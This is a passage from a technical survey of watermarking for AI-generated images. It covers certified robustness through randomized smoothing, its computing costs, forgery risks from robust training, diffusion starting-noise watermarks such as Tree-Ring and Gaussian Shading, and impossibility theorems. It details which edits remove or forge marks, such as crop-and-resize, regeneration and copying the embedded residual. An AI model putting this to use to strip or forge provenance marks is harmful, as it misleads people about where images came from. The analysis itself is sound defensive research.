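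Jiang and colleagues give more direct evidence. They kept HiDDeN's structural similarity at about 0.94 when training with noise at σ = 0.1 by raising the weight on image quality in the training objective from 0.7 to 2. For HiDDeN on COCO at the same nominal σ, Zhang and colleagues report that structural similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.85. The comparison is rough, because their message had 100 bits instead of 30 and the two experiments may have used different pixel scales. No similar result exists for σ = 0.5.

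### Whether a mark at 20 dB is invisible

A watermark at 19.92 dB falls short of the image quality expected in other work on watermarks. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) puts satisfactory quality at 30 to 50 dB. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) scales every mark to 42 dB before comparing methods; a mark at 19.92 dB is almost 13 times as strong as that. *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026) reports that some pictures show visible traces under magnification, although its marks exceed 36 dB.

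PSNR alone cannot show whether people would notice the watermark. Brightening a whole picture by 26 levels also gives about 20 dB, and a viewer who never saw the original might not notice. But structural similarity, which responds more to changes in texture and local contrast, also fell for StegaStamp on COCO, from 0.93 to 0.72. A study with human viewers would test this properly. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, report that Google developed its own image watermark mainly through such studies, because they consider automated measures unreliable. They also point out that robust watermarking with a large message is trivial if the mark may be visible. A certified watermark at 20 dB therefore solves a much easier problem than an invisible watermark has to.

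StegaStamp was an unfavourable starting point. In tests by Abud and colleagues, it had the lowest PSNR and structural similarity of all the methods, while InvisMark reached a PSNR of about 50 dB with competitive robustness. They conclude that robustness and invisibility need not conflict, which holds for the edits they tested but not for worst-case pixel changes. At 50 dB, a watermark moves a 128 × 128 image an ℓ2 distance of only 0.70, so its certified radii against removal and forgery can total at most 0.70.

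The conflict is less severe in larger images, though the same radius then covers a smaller change per pixel. A mark of length 22.4 spread over 512 × 512 pixels would have a PSNR of 32 dB instead of 20 dB.

### Decoder runs per picture

An ordinary detector runs its decoder once per picture. Jiang and colleagues' smoothed detector ran it 100 times in the attack tests and 10,000 times for certification, and W-CR's detector ran it 100,000 times. On StegaStamp, certification took 4.46 seconds for a COCO picture and 12.7 seconds for an ImageNet one.

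The table shows the load for a service that checks a million pictures a day. The last column is calculated from W-CR's speed on COCO, about 22,000 decoder runs per second, assuming that time is proportional to the number of copies.

| Copies per picture | Decoder runs per day | Runs per second | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 12 | less than 1 |
| 100 | 100 million | 1,200 | less than 1 |
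| 10,000 | 10 billion | 116,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1.2 million | 52 |

Larger networks and pictures require more computation. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies. At that speed, the service would need about 1,300 processors.

Most of this work is unnecessary at detection time. A provider can certify its marked picture once, before release, so the detector only has to decide whether a file carries the mark. This matters because decoders may run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, checking much of what people share online, as Gowal and colleagues expect. But they also want watermarking to add less than 10% to the time needed to generate a picture. A 4.46-second certification would meet that target only if generation took at least 45 seconds, so a provider might have to certify in the background or use fewer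 copies.

Using fewer copies for detection makes it more likely that Cohen and colleagues' procedure will return no answer, which happens when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it returned no answer for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. To return an answer at an error rate of 0.1%, it needs at least 67 of 100 copies to agree, which an attacker just inside the certified radius may be able to prevent.

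The detector is almost certain to get 67 votes only if about 80% of all possible noisy copies pass after the attack. This requirement reduces the certified radius by 0.84σ, so a picture certified at 3.20σ with 10,000 copies is reliably detectable with 100 copies only up to about 2.36σ.

### Stopping early

Certification can also use fewer copies. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20%. The loss may be larger for a noise-trained watermark decoder, whose radii often reach the maximum that the number of copies can certify. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers that maximum by 35%.

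A provider that only needs to know whether a picture reaches a chosen radius can often stop much earlier than a standard test, which fixes the number of copies in advance. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that fixing the number wastes effort when the answer is clear after ten copies. If 100,000 copies are too few, the test cannot add more, because it has already used up its permitted failure probability α.

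Voráček's solution divides α among a series of checks. One version checks the count after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and allows the k-th check a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to α, so the overall confidence holds whenever the test stops. If α = 0.001 and every copy passes, this schedule certifies a radius of σ after 64 copies, 2σ after 512 and 3σ after 16,384.

### The certificate does not cover the plain decoder

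The guarantee no longer applies if a provider certifies its images using 10,000 noisy copies of each but saves money by running the plain decoder only once on each incoming file.

A high pass rate on noisy copies of a picture is not evidence that the plain decoder works on images close to the original. The noisy copies lie far outside the certified radius, so the plain decoder could fail at many points within it without affecting the vote. Linear detectors are the exception because, as Cohen and colleagues proved, smoothing does not change their outputs. Changing the decoder's weights, the noise level or the threshold produces a different detector, which needs new certificates.

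Combining the two detectors preserves only part of the guarantee. Suppose the service flags a file immediately if the plain decoder finds a mark, and otherwise runs the smoothed detector. The removal certificate still holds, because the smoothed detector catches every marked picture within its radius, but the forgery certificate fails because an attacker only has to fool the plain decoder. If the service instead dismisses a file immediately when the plain decoder finds nothing, it keeps the forgery certificate and loses the removal certificate. This second arrangement saves far more computing, since most files on the web are probably unmarked, but watermark providers usually want protection against removal most.

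### What 99.9% confidence means over many pictures

The confidence level refers to the random noise drawn during certification. If a picture is not robust at the stated radius, the procedure still certifies it with a probability of at most 0.1%. For a million pictures, this allows up to 1,000 false certificates. The true number is probably lower, because a robust picture cannot receive a false certificate. If 95% of the pictures are robust, the expected number is at most 50.

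However, 99.9% is not the probability that a particular certificate is correct. Suppose only 10,000 of a million pictures are robust and the procedure certifies them all. It may also certify up to 990 of the others, and 9% of all certificates would then be false. A provider that repeats a failed certification until it succeeds raises the error rate. With ten attempts, the probability of certifying a picture that is not robust can reach nearly 1%.

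For results on a test set, Cohen and colleagues give a correction. If a share A of m test pictures receives certificates, then with probability at least 1 − ρ, the truly robust share is at least

[A − α − √(2α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

With W-CR's 500 test images and both α and ρ set to 0.001, the correction lowers a certified accuracy of 100% to at least 99.0%, and one of 96.6% to at least 95.6%. The correction shrinks as the test set grows.

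A provider could also demand 99.9% confidence that *all* certificates for a million pictures are correct. Dividing the allowed failure probability equally gives each picture a limit of 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 copies, this lowers the sampling ceiling from 3.20σ to 2.87σ, and tripling the number of copies restores it. Strict confidence therefore requires little extra computation compared with a larger radius.

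### Noise training makes the mark easier to copy

Zhang and colleagues also found that the difference between a marked picture and its original contains much of the hidden message, and that robust training usually leaves more of the message there. Someone who obtains the difference can use it to forge the mark on an unrelated picture. The table shows the average share of message bits that StegaStamp's decoder read correctly from such forgeries, where chance would give 50%.

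| Training | COCO | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| No noise training | 66.5% | 84.8% |
| W-CR, pixel noise | 91.1–96.7% | 92.1–98.7% |
| W-CR, warps | 78.0–81.8% | 91.6–95.4% |
| Ordinary robustness training | 99.0% | 100.0% |

If detection required 74 of 100 bits to match, the average COCO forgery would fail without noise training and pass easily with it. Ordinary robustness training made forgery even easier, so the weakness comes from training for robustness in general rather than from the certificate.

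Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations: the encoder puts more of the message into the picture, and the decoder becomes better at reading it through disturbances. The decoder may treat the unrelated picture under a forged mark as another disturbance. The strong pattern that lowers image quality therefore also makes the forgery work.

Forged HiDDeN marks scored close to chance, at 56% to 61% with pixel noise. But HiDDeN's decoder reads genuine marks less accurately too, so it is hard to tell whether HiDDeN hides its message better.

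These results assume that the forger has both the marked picture and the original, which a provider would not normally release. When the forger had to estimate the original, accuracy for W-CR's StegaStamp on COCO fell to between 66% and 73%. The average forgery would fail at a threshold of 74 bits, though individual ones might pass. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for StegaStamp without noise training, so it is unclear how much robust training helps a forger who lacks the original.

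### A partial remedy

To reduce the leak, W-IR adds a goal to the encoder's training based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The marked picture should reveal as much as possible about the message, and its difference from the original as little as possible. Nobody can calculate mutual information directly for whole pictures, so Zhang and colleagues compare the decoder's outputs for the marked picture and for the difference, and train the encoder to make those outputs more different.

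With pixel noise at σ = 0.1, this remedy lowered the bit accuracy of forgeries from 76.79% to 69.49%, averaged over both watermarks and both collections. But about 70% of the improvement came from HiDDeN, where the forgeries were already weak. For StegaStamp, accuracy fell only from 91.10% to 88.42% on COCO and from 98.61% to 92.95% on CelebA-HQ, and most of those forgeries would probably still pass. The remedy lowered accuracy more for warp-trained StegaStamp on COCO, from 81.34% to 71.18%.

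Certified accuracy hardly changed, but image quality declined again. At σ = 0.1, StegaStamp's PSNR fell from 27.22 to 24.78 dB on COCO and from 30.01 to 23.37 dB on CelebA-HQ.

### Why a forgery certificate does not prevent copying

The forgery bound of Jiang and colleagues covers only changes to an unmarked picture that are shorter than the certified radius. A copied StegaStamp pattern is far longer than that. On COCO at σ = 0.1, its length is about 9.7, while the largest radius W-CR can certify by sampling is 0.38. At σ = 0.5, the figures are 22.4 and 1.9. Copied marks could therefore pass detection even if every unmarked picture had a valid certificate.

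A larger radius cannot close this gap. The encoder marks pictures by adding patterns of this length, and the detector has to accept the results. Rejecting copied patterns for their length would mean rejecting genuine marks too, so the detector would have to check whether a pattern belongs to the picture that carries it. One way to tie the two together is to compute each message from a secret key and the original picture. According to Zhang and colleagues, this stops outsiders from linking pictures by the same user, but the provider has to keep every original, and the mark can still be forged.

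## Watermarks placed in a diffusion model's starting noise

A diffusion model makes each picture from an array of random numbers, and a provider can choose those numbers so that they carry a watermark. Such a mark changes the whole picture instead of adding a faint pattern to it. Song and colleagues measured a PSNR of about 10 dB between pictures made from the same seeds with and without one of these marks. For a 512 × 512 picture, this is an ℓ2 distance of about 280, while a pattern added at 40 dB has a length of 8.9. The limit that a mark's length places on its certified radius is therefore much looser here. But the proofs published with these watermarks cover false alarms, the distribution of the marked pictures, or random errors in the recovered noise, not pixel changes.

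### From noise to picture and back

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have mixed with Gaussian noise:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε.

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ā_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A network learns to estimate ε from x_t. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeats three operations:

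1. Estimate the noise in the current array.
2. Remove it, which gives a rough guess at the clean picture.
3. Mix this guess with the estimated noise again, at the next lower noise level.

This procedure, DDIM sampling, adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. Stable Diffusion 2.1 works on a compressed picture of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, which a decoder network expands to 512 × 512 pixels.

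To recover the noise, the detector compresses the picture and runs the generation steps in reverse, assuming that the estimated noise barely changes from one step to the next. It doesn't have the user's prompt, so it can use an empty one. The result is approximate even for an unedited picture. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that about 90% of the recovered numbers have the right sign.

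### Tree-Ring and its false-alarm probability

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of mark. The method takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise and overwrites a disc at its centre with concentric rings, each with one constant value. Rotating the noise would rotate its Fourier transform, which leaves the rings unchanged. This symmetry need not carry over to the generated image, which is what an attacker would rotate, but Wen and colleagues found that much of it does.

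The detector compares the recovered values yᵢ inside the disc with the secret ring values kᵢ:

score = (1/σ²) · Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|².

A low score indicates a watermark. If the noise recovered from an unmarked picture is Gaussian with variance σ², the score follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. The detector can then calculate the probability that an unmarked picture would score as low as the one being tested.

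This false-alarm probability depends on the Gaussian assumption, which Wen and colleagues support with a histogram rather than a proof. They also estimate σ² from the same values, so the distribution is approximate. In Dao and colleagues' tests on X-rays, some Tree-Ring keys exceeded the nominal false positive rate, which shows that the error can matter. Xu and colleagues call Tree-Ring and its successors "probabilistically-certified", but that certificate covers only false alarms.

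The evidence for robustness comes from tests. With Stable Diffusion 2, the ring watermark had an AUROC of 0.935 after a 75-degree rotation and an average of 0.975 across unedited images and six types of edit, but its average detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 69.4%. A version with random values instead of rings had an AUROC of 0.486 after rotation, no better than guessing.

### Marks in the signs of the noise

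*Gaussian Shading* (2024) presents a watermark and a proof that it does not reduce image quality. In its basic form, a secret key fixes the sign of every number in the starting noise, and the generator draws only the sizes at random. The detector recovers the noise and checks whether unusually many signs match those set by the key. According to *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), the method scrambles its message with a stream cipher so the signs look random.

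*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) points out that this proof covers only one picture at a time. A single picture made with a random key has the same distribution as an unmarked one, but pictures made with the same key share all their signs and resemble one another. In the paper's tests with a fixed key, a standard measure of the difference between pictures from the same prompt fell from 0.757 to 0.650. Drawing new signs for every picture would avoid this, but detection would then require knowing which signs to look for.

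Their own watermark solves this problem with a pseudorandom code. For each picture, the provider draws a new codeword c of +1s and −1s and ordinary Gaussian noise y, then sets each starting value to cᵢ · |yᵢ|. The signs of real Gaussian noise are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the result looks like ordinary noise as long as the codewords look random. Someone with the key can still recognise a codeword because it satisfies many secret parity checks, each of which tests the product of a few signs.

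Gunn and colleagues prove two things:

- If the code is pseudorandom, no efficient program can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key, even after requesting many of them. Its advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of noise values.
- For any picture made independently of the key, the probability of a false alarm is at most a chosen F. This is an average over random keys, like Luminark's bound.

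The parameters used in the paper's experiments do not meet the conditions for the first proof, and the paper advises against using the scheme where undetectability is critical. Still, a classifier trained on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images did no better than chance on new ones, though it learned to recognise every other watermark tested. Undetectability therefore blocks attacks that train a substitute detector and then look for changes that fool it.

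### Errors in the noise and changes to pixels

Francati and colleagues explain that the code is also guaranteed to tolerate any rate of independent sign errors below one half, if it is long enough, and they prove that no code can do better. An attacker who replaces every sign with a random one changes about half of them and erases the codeword, so a detector that flagged the result would also have to flag random strings.

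This limit barely constrains watermarks that work directly on pixels. Each pixel entry has 256 possible values, so the theorem allows a mark to survive until an attacker has changed more than 255/256 of the entries, which would destroy the picture.

A practical code reaches its limit earlier. Gunn and colleagues mostly used checks on three signs. If a share e of the signs is wrong, independently of one another, such a check still holds with probability

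½ + ½ · (1 − 2e)³,

ignoring a little noise that the code adds on purpose. This is 75.6% at e = 10%, 51.6% at 34% and 50.003% at 48%. Random signs pass half the checks, and with 16,000 checks the share that pass varies by about 0.4 percentage points by chance. A share of 51.6% is therefore still detectable, but 50.003% is not.

Gaussian Shading can tolerate more errors by repeating its message. A 256-bit message has 64 noise values for each bit, and a majority vote among their signs is right about 95% of the time even if 40% of the signs are wrong. At that error rate, a three-sign check holds only 50.4% of the time.

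None of this shows which picture edits cause how many sign errors. Francati and colleagues measured this for the pseudorandom-code watermark on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Edit | Wrong signs in the recovered noise |
|---|---|
| None | about 10% |
| Red raised by 10 levels | under 10% |
| All colours raised by 75 levels | 12% |
| Random colour shifts of up to 50 levels | up to 23% |
| JPEG compression, quality 15 | 32% |
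| Slight crop, then resizing | near 50% |

Only the last edit removed the watermark, although the picture looked almost the same. Cropping the picture and filling the border with black gave an error rate of 16.7%, and shrinking it and enlarging it again gave 12.1%. The damage therefore seems to come from the change of scale rather than from the lost border or the interpolation.

The size of the pixel change hardly predicts these results. Raising all colours by 75 levels changes a 512 × 512 picture by up to 261 in ℓ2 norm, about 800 times the smoothed decoders' ceiling of 0.32. Yet it added only about two percentage points of error. The code's guarantee also requires errors to be independent, and the errors from a real edit are not.

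A pixel certificate would need a bound on how far a pixel change can move the recovered noise. Raising the error rate from 10% to 50% requires flipping at least 40% of the signs, and the values closest to zero need the smallest changes to flip. For 16,384 standard normal values, this takes an ℓ2 change of at least 24, about a fifth of the noise's ℓ2 norm of 128. The remaining step is to bound how much the inversion magnifies a pixel change.

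### A bound made of Lipschitz constants

Yeh, Yu and colleagues derive such a bound in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* and conclude that the whole approach is intrinsically limited.

The paper first proves that the recovered noise is not invariant to rotation, scaling or shifting. If generation is exactly invertible, two different compressed pictures cannot come from the same noise, so an edited picture must give different noise. The paper also argues that even the Fourier–Mellin transform, a classical way to cancel these edits, does not restore the match. But every invertible process gives different outputs for different inputs, and a detector only needs the recovered mark to stay within a threshold distance R of the original.

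They then bound that distance. Let r be an allowance for the errors that occur without any edit, and L_T the Lipschitz constant of the edit. For edits that move no picture too far,

distance ≤ L_inv · (1 + L_T) · L_gen · r.

L_gen is the product of the constants for every stage from the mark to the picture, and L_inv is the product for every stage from the picture back to the mark. The diffusion steps contribute a factor of at most √(ā₀/ā_T) to L_gen and at most √((1 − ā_T)/(1 − ā₀)) to L_inv. Both bounds exceed 1, and with Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule they are about 15 and 34.

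Measurements in the same paper show how loose this bound is. For Tree-Ring, the threshold R was 77.12, and unedited marked pictures had an average distance of 53.72. Leaving a picture alone counts as an edit with L_T = 1, and for an exactly invertible process L_inv · L_gen is at least 1. The bound is then at least 2 × 53.72 ≈ 107, so it cannot guarantee detection of even an untouched picture. Detection can still succeed when the bound exceeds the threshold, since the largest distance measured for an untouched marked picture was 60.53, well within R.

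One of the proofs includes the stronger claim that inversion almost always magnifies a difference by at least the factor that equals 34 here. This cannot hold in general, though it would be evidence of real damage if it did. Stable Diffusion's compressed pictures have roughly unit variance, so two unrelated ones are about 181 apart. A 34-fold increase would put their recovered noises about 6,200 apart, but two arrays of Euclidean length 128 can be at most 256 apart. The proof assumes that the part of a difference that the denoiser keeps is perpendicular to the difference itself, which is not generally true.

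The paper's formulas suggest that inversion can magnify a change up to 34 times if the denoiser would remove it as noise, and shrink it up to 15 times if the denoiser would keep it as picture content. This may explain why a strong uniform colour shift barely affects the recovered signs.

These formulas assume an ideal denoiser, which always returns the best possible estimate of the clean picture. The bound on generation also assumes that noisy pictures have a log-concave distribution, which can have only one peak. If a clean value is instead either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best estimate has a slope of 4 at the midpoint, above the proof's limit of 1. Real pictures fall into many clusters, so the true constant may be larger than the formula's value.

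Exact invertibility fails in practice too. Yeh and colleagues generated pictures with a guidance scale of 7.5, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, but inverted them with a scale of 1. They acknowledge that both assumptions may not hold.

For an ideal denoiser, the inversion constant alone gives a more useful result. Erasing a pseudorandom-code mark requires changing the recovered noise by at least 24, and therefore the compressed picture by at least 24/34 ≈ 0.7. Converting this to a pixel radius would also require a bound on the encoder that compresses the picture.

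### Detection after rotation, cropping and compression

Yeh and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of weakness than their bound is. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 pairs of marked and unmarked pictures. They also ran StirMark, an established set of watermark attacks, on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked pictures. The table gives the share of Tree-Ring pictures detected at that false positive rate.

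| Edit | Detected |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | 99.7% |
| Random bending | 99.9% |
| Mirror flip | 100% |
| Rotation by 2° | 100% |
| Rotation by 5° | 55.0% |
| Rotation by 10° | 29.3% |
| Rotation by 45° | 19.2% |
| Rotation by 90° | 99.5% |
| Cropping by 5% | 100% |
| Cropping by 10% | 10.7% |

The main text describes Tree-Ring as not vulnerable to rotation, unlike a watermark with a square pattern, but the detector missed 45% of marked pictures after StirMark rotated them by 5 degrees. Part of this discrepancy may come from how different software handles the corners of a rotated picture.

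Detection depends on the watermark's pattern as well as on the inversion. When StirMark scaled one dimension of the image to 80%, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell to 6.5% in one direction and 44.7% in the other. RingID uses the same kind of inversion with a different pattern, and its rate stayed above 99% in both directions, so inversion alone doesn't explain Tree-Ring's drop.

Doubling the strength of RingID's pattern widened the gap between marked and unmarked pictures, but it also raised the FID from 45 to 429. FID measures how far a set of pictures departs from a reference set. Yeh and colleagues do not report it for smaller increases in strength.

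### Marks that survive, and a different detector

Besides brightening, Song and colleagues applied seven edits to their Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, 1,000 for each method. The table gives F1 scores for four of these edits.

| Watermark | JPEG | Blur | Noise | Crop and resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GaussMarker | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
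| Pseudorandom code | 0.739 | 0.020 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| SERUM | 0.998 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.922 |
| RivaGAN, added after generation | 0.919 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.950 |

Gaussian Shading had a perfect score on all seven edits other than crop-and-resize, and it had no errors after AI super-resolution and denoising. These results do not fit a general claim that such marks lack robustness.

SERUM also places its pattern in the starting noise, but a trained network reads the pattern directly from the image, without running generation backwards. It kept an F1 score of 0.922 after crop-and-resize, while Gaussian Shading detected no watermarks. The weakness therefore seems to come from recovering the noise by inversion rather than from placing the watermark in it.

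The pseudorandom-code watermark did much worse here than in earlier tests. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, Gunn and colleagues detected it in every unedited picture and in 94% of pictures after JPEG compression at quality 20. If there were no false alarms, Song and colleagues' scores imply that the detector missed the watermark in about 6% of unedited pictures and 41% of compressed ones. The newer generator or a less accurate inversion may have caused more sign errors from the start, and three-sign checks work poorly when many signs are wrong.

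### The case for marks added after generation

Yeh and colleagues recommend post-hoc watermarks because their detectors avoid the diffusion steps that magnify errors. RivaGAN's score for crop-and-resize supports this advice for geometric edits. But RivaGAN did worse than starting-noise watermarks on restoration, scoring 0.37 after super-resolution and 0.04 after denoising.

The theoretical argument for post-hoc marks is weaker. Yeh and colleagues recommend PixelSeal, among other methods, but its decoder had an estimated local Lipschitz constant of 1,079 in the measurements discussed earlier. If large constants counted against starting-noise marks, they would count against PixelSeal too. Yeh and colleagues also do not test the methods they recommend alongside the ones they criticise.

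A watermark added during generation doesn't have to be in the starting noise. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) train a watermark on compressed representations of images and then build it into the generator or its decoder. They report competitive robustness and up to 20 times the speed of comparable pixel-based methods.

### What a pixel certificate would take

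Randomized smoothing uses only a detector's outputs, so it could certify a starting-noise mark against small pixel changes without a Lipschitz constant. The main obstacle is the detector's running time. In Song and colleagues' tests, Gaussian Shading's detector took 1.56 seconds per picture and the pseudorandom-code detector took 3.44 seconds. Running them on 10,000 noisy copies would take 4.3 and 9.6 hours, respectively. CLaW's detector, which does not use inversion, would need about two minutes. With 100 copies, Gaussian Shading's detector would still take 2.6 minutes to check an incoming file.

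## Changes that no certificate covers

A certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside its set, and some of these changes are hard to notice. Suppose someone redraws a 128 × 128 picture of a beach with every grain of sand in a new place. A viewer would probably call it the same picture. But if the brightness of the sand varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two versions differ by about 31 in ℓ2 norm. That is nearly 100 times the smoothed decoders' sampling ceiling of 0.32, and 14 times the length of a mark embedded at 40 dB. Smoothing over parameters doesn't help, because no short list of numbers describes every way to redraw a beach. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (2025) and *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) both report that regenerating a picture with an AI model tends to remove marks made of faint pixel changes.

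In 2023, two groups proved limits on what any watermark can withstand.

### Any equally good picture will do

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand* (a different group from the designers of W-CR), distinguish between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark resists a stated set of changes, which is what a certificate proves. A strong one resists every attacker with limited computing power, unless the attacker noticeably lowers the quality of the picture. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under three conditions:

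- The attacker can score how well any picture answers the prompt.
- The attacker can draw random variations of a picture, and at least a fixed share of them are no worse than the picture they came from.
- These variations connect all sufficiently good pictures, so that where a long chain of them ends does not depend on where it began.

The proof follows a chain of good pictures that starts from the marked one. The secret key can influence the chain only through this first picture, since the attacker's variations and scores do not use the key. After enough steps, the first picture has almost no effect on the current one, so the current one is almost independent of the key. If the detector's false positive rate over random keys is F, it flags such a picture with probability at most about F, so the attacker succeeds with probability nearly 1 − F.

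The main theorem requires the third condition only for pictures of at least median quality, and the chain may fail when the marked picture is worse than that. The theorem therefore gives a success rate of about (1 − F)/2, where F is the false positive rate. If the condition also holds at lower quality levels, the rate approaches 1 − F. When F is 1%, the two rates are 49.5% and 99%.

The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even the watermarking method, and the result holds even if the detector knows the prompt. However, the number of variations needed grows with the chain's mixing time, which is the number of steps until the starting picture stops mattering. The theorem does not establish the mixing time for real pictures. If it were extremely long, the theorem would still be true but the attack would be impractical.

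### Which condition a designer could deny

The first condition fails where quality is hard to check. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that this is true of computer programs, because no efficient method can verify that a changed program still does what the prompt asked. The objection is weaker for pictures, because people can judge them at a glance and Zhang and colleagues point to several automatic scores that an attacker could use.

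The third condition is easier to doubt. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which revisits the theorem, stresses that the chain must not get trapped in one group of outputs. It also notes that the mixing time depends on step size and that the attacker has trouble knowing when to stop. Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking also needs many good outputs to choose from, so the provider cannot mark the output if a prompt has only one right answer. But the existence of many good pictures does not guarantee that small changes connect them. For example, moving a person from the left of a scene to the right in small steps might produce many bad pictures.

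A designer can also question the theorem's definition of success, which is based on how well a picture fits the prompt, not on how closely it matches the marked picture. An attacker who wants any attractive beach scene can let the content change, but one who wants to pass off a particular fake photograph has to keep it. If every step must preserve the original's content, the picture at the end of the chain still depends on the one at the start. It may then also depend on the key, and the proof no longer applies.

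### A limit for faint marks

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a limit that needs no quality score. It depends on the Wasserstein distance W between the population of marked pictures and the population of unmarked ones. W is the smallest average ℓ2 distance that can be achieved by pairing each marked picture with an unmarked one.

Now suppose that every picture, marked or not, receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation s per value, followed by any processing at all. In the notation used here, the theorem states that for every detector

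false negative rate + false positive rate ≥ 2Φ(−W / 2s).

The proof uses the same overlapping noise clouds as randomized smoothing:

1. Take one marked and one unmarked picture at distance w. The best possible test between their noise clouds puts its cutoff halfway, and is wrong with probability Φ(−w / 2s) in each direction.
2. Later processing cannot help the detector, because it adds no information about which cloud a picture came from.
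3. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound for W. The average of the separate bounds is never lower than the bound at the average distance, because the curve 2Φ(−w / 2s) bends upwards.

| W divided by s | The two error rates add up to at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 4.6% |
| 6 | 0.3% |

Saberi and colleagues consider the bound substantial at realistic distances, but it depends heavily on the length of the mark. For a 128 × 128 picture marked at 40 dB, W is at most about 2.2, and guaranteeing total errors of 32% would take noise with s = 1.1, which is more than the range from black to white. At 50 dB, s = 0.35 would be enough. For a 512 × 512 picture, both noise levels are four times as large. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the processed picture resembles the original, so a plain grey rectangle would satisfy it. Where regeneration defeats a mark with much less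 noise than the bound requires, the cause is probably a weakness in the decoder rather than the limit described by the theorem.

A designer can avoid the bound by making W large. Marks in a diffusion model's starting noise seem to do this, since pictures made from the same seed with and without such a mark can be about 280 apart. But this distance is only an upper limit on W, because pairing the pictures differently might give a much smaller distance. Saberi and colleagues also extend the theorem to compressed representations of pictures, so a mark that is large in pixels but small in that space may still be vulnerable. They conclude that robust watermarking is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible".

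### Why the theorems do not contradict the certificates

Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns every picture that answers the prompt equally well, and most of them lie far outside any certified radius. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated 128 × 128 pictures are typically about 78 apart, or 245 times a radius of 0.32. Zhang and colleagues say that a watermark may be able to resist an attacker who must stay within a fixed distance of the original.

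No useful certificate could cover the larger set, which contains every good answer to the prompt. The detector would have to flag all of them, including pictures that other people made without the key, so its false positive rate on those pictures would be 100%. This argument does not depend on any of the three conditions, which matter only for showing that an attacker can find an unflagged picture efficiently.

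The limit of Saberi and colleagues agrees with the certificates exactly. Suppose a mark moves a picture by a distance d, and a decoder is right on a share p of noisy copies of both the marked and the unmarked version. Its two error rates then add up to 2(1 − p), so the theorem requires 1 − p ≥ Φ(−d / 2σ). Rearranging this gives

σ · Φ⁻¹(p) ≤ d / 2.

The left side is the certified radius, so the theorem gives the same limit as the earlier argument that the certified regions around the two pictures cannot overlap.

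### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

A certificate would be more useful if it covered every picture that looks the same to a person as the watermarked one. One way to measure this similarity is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from pictures. Developers train the network to give similar pictures similar lists.

Robustness is easier to prove in embedding distance than in visual appearance. A detector that reads only the embedding can add Gaussian noise to it instead of to the pixels, and its certified radius is again σ · Φ⁻¹(p). To cover what people see, a proof must show that every edit that preserves the picture's appearance moves the embedding by less than the radius. It must also show that pictures that look clearly different stay outside the radius, or the detector would have to accept them too. No formula defines "looks the same",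 so researchers can check both conditions only on samples, and an attacker could search for exceptions.

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) tested how well leading embedding networks tell edited copies of a picture from different pictures. SSCD, one of the best, had an AUROC of 0.986, but deliberate changes of at most four grey levels per value reduced it to 0.057. Random guessing would score 0.5, so SSCD was usually rating different pictures as more alike than two versions of the same one. DINOv2 resisted better, but every network they tested was vulnerable.

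A certificate in embedding distance could therefore fail to cover changes that a viewer would hardly see. Fairoze and colleagues did find that networks better at the ordinary task also tended to resist attack better, though the relationship was weak.

### Marks in what a picture shows

Francati and colleagues suggest that much greater robustness may require using a picture's meaning or structure. Luminark's watermark already affects the content of some pictures, and Jovanović and colleagues note that their token watermark can too.

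Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, leave every picture as the generator made it and put the mark in the choice between pictures:

1. The provider generates N complete pictures for the same prompt.
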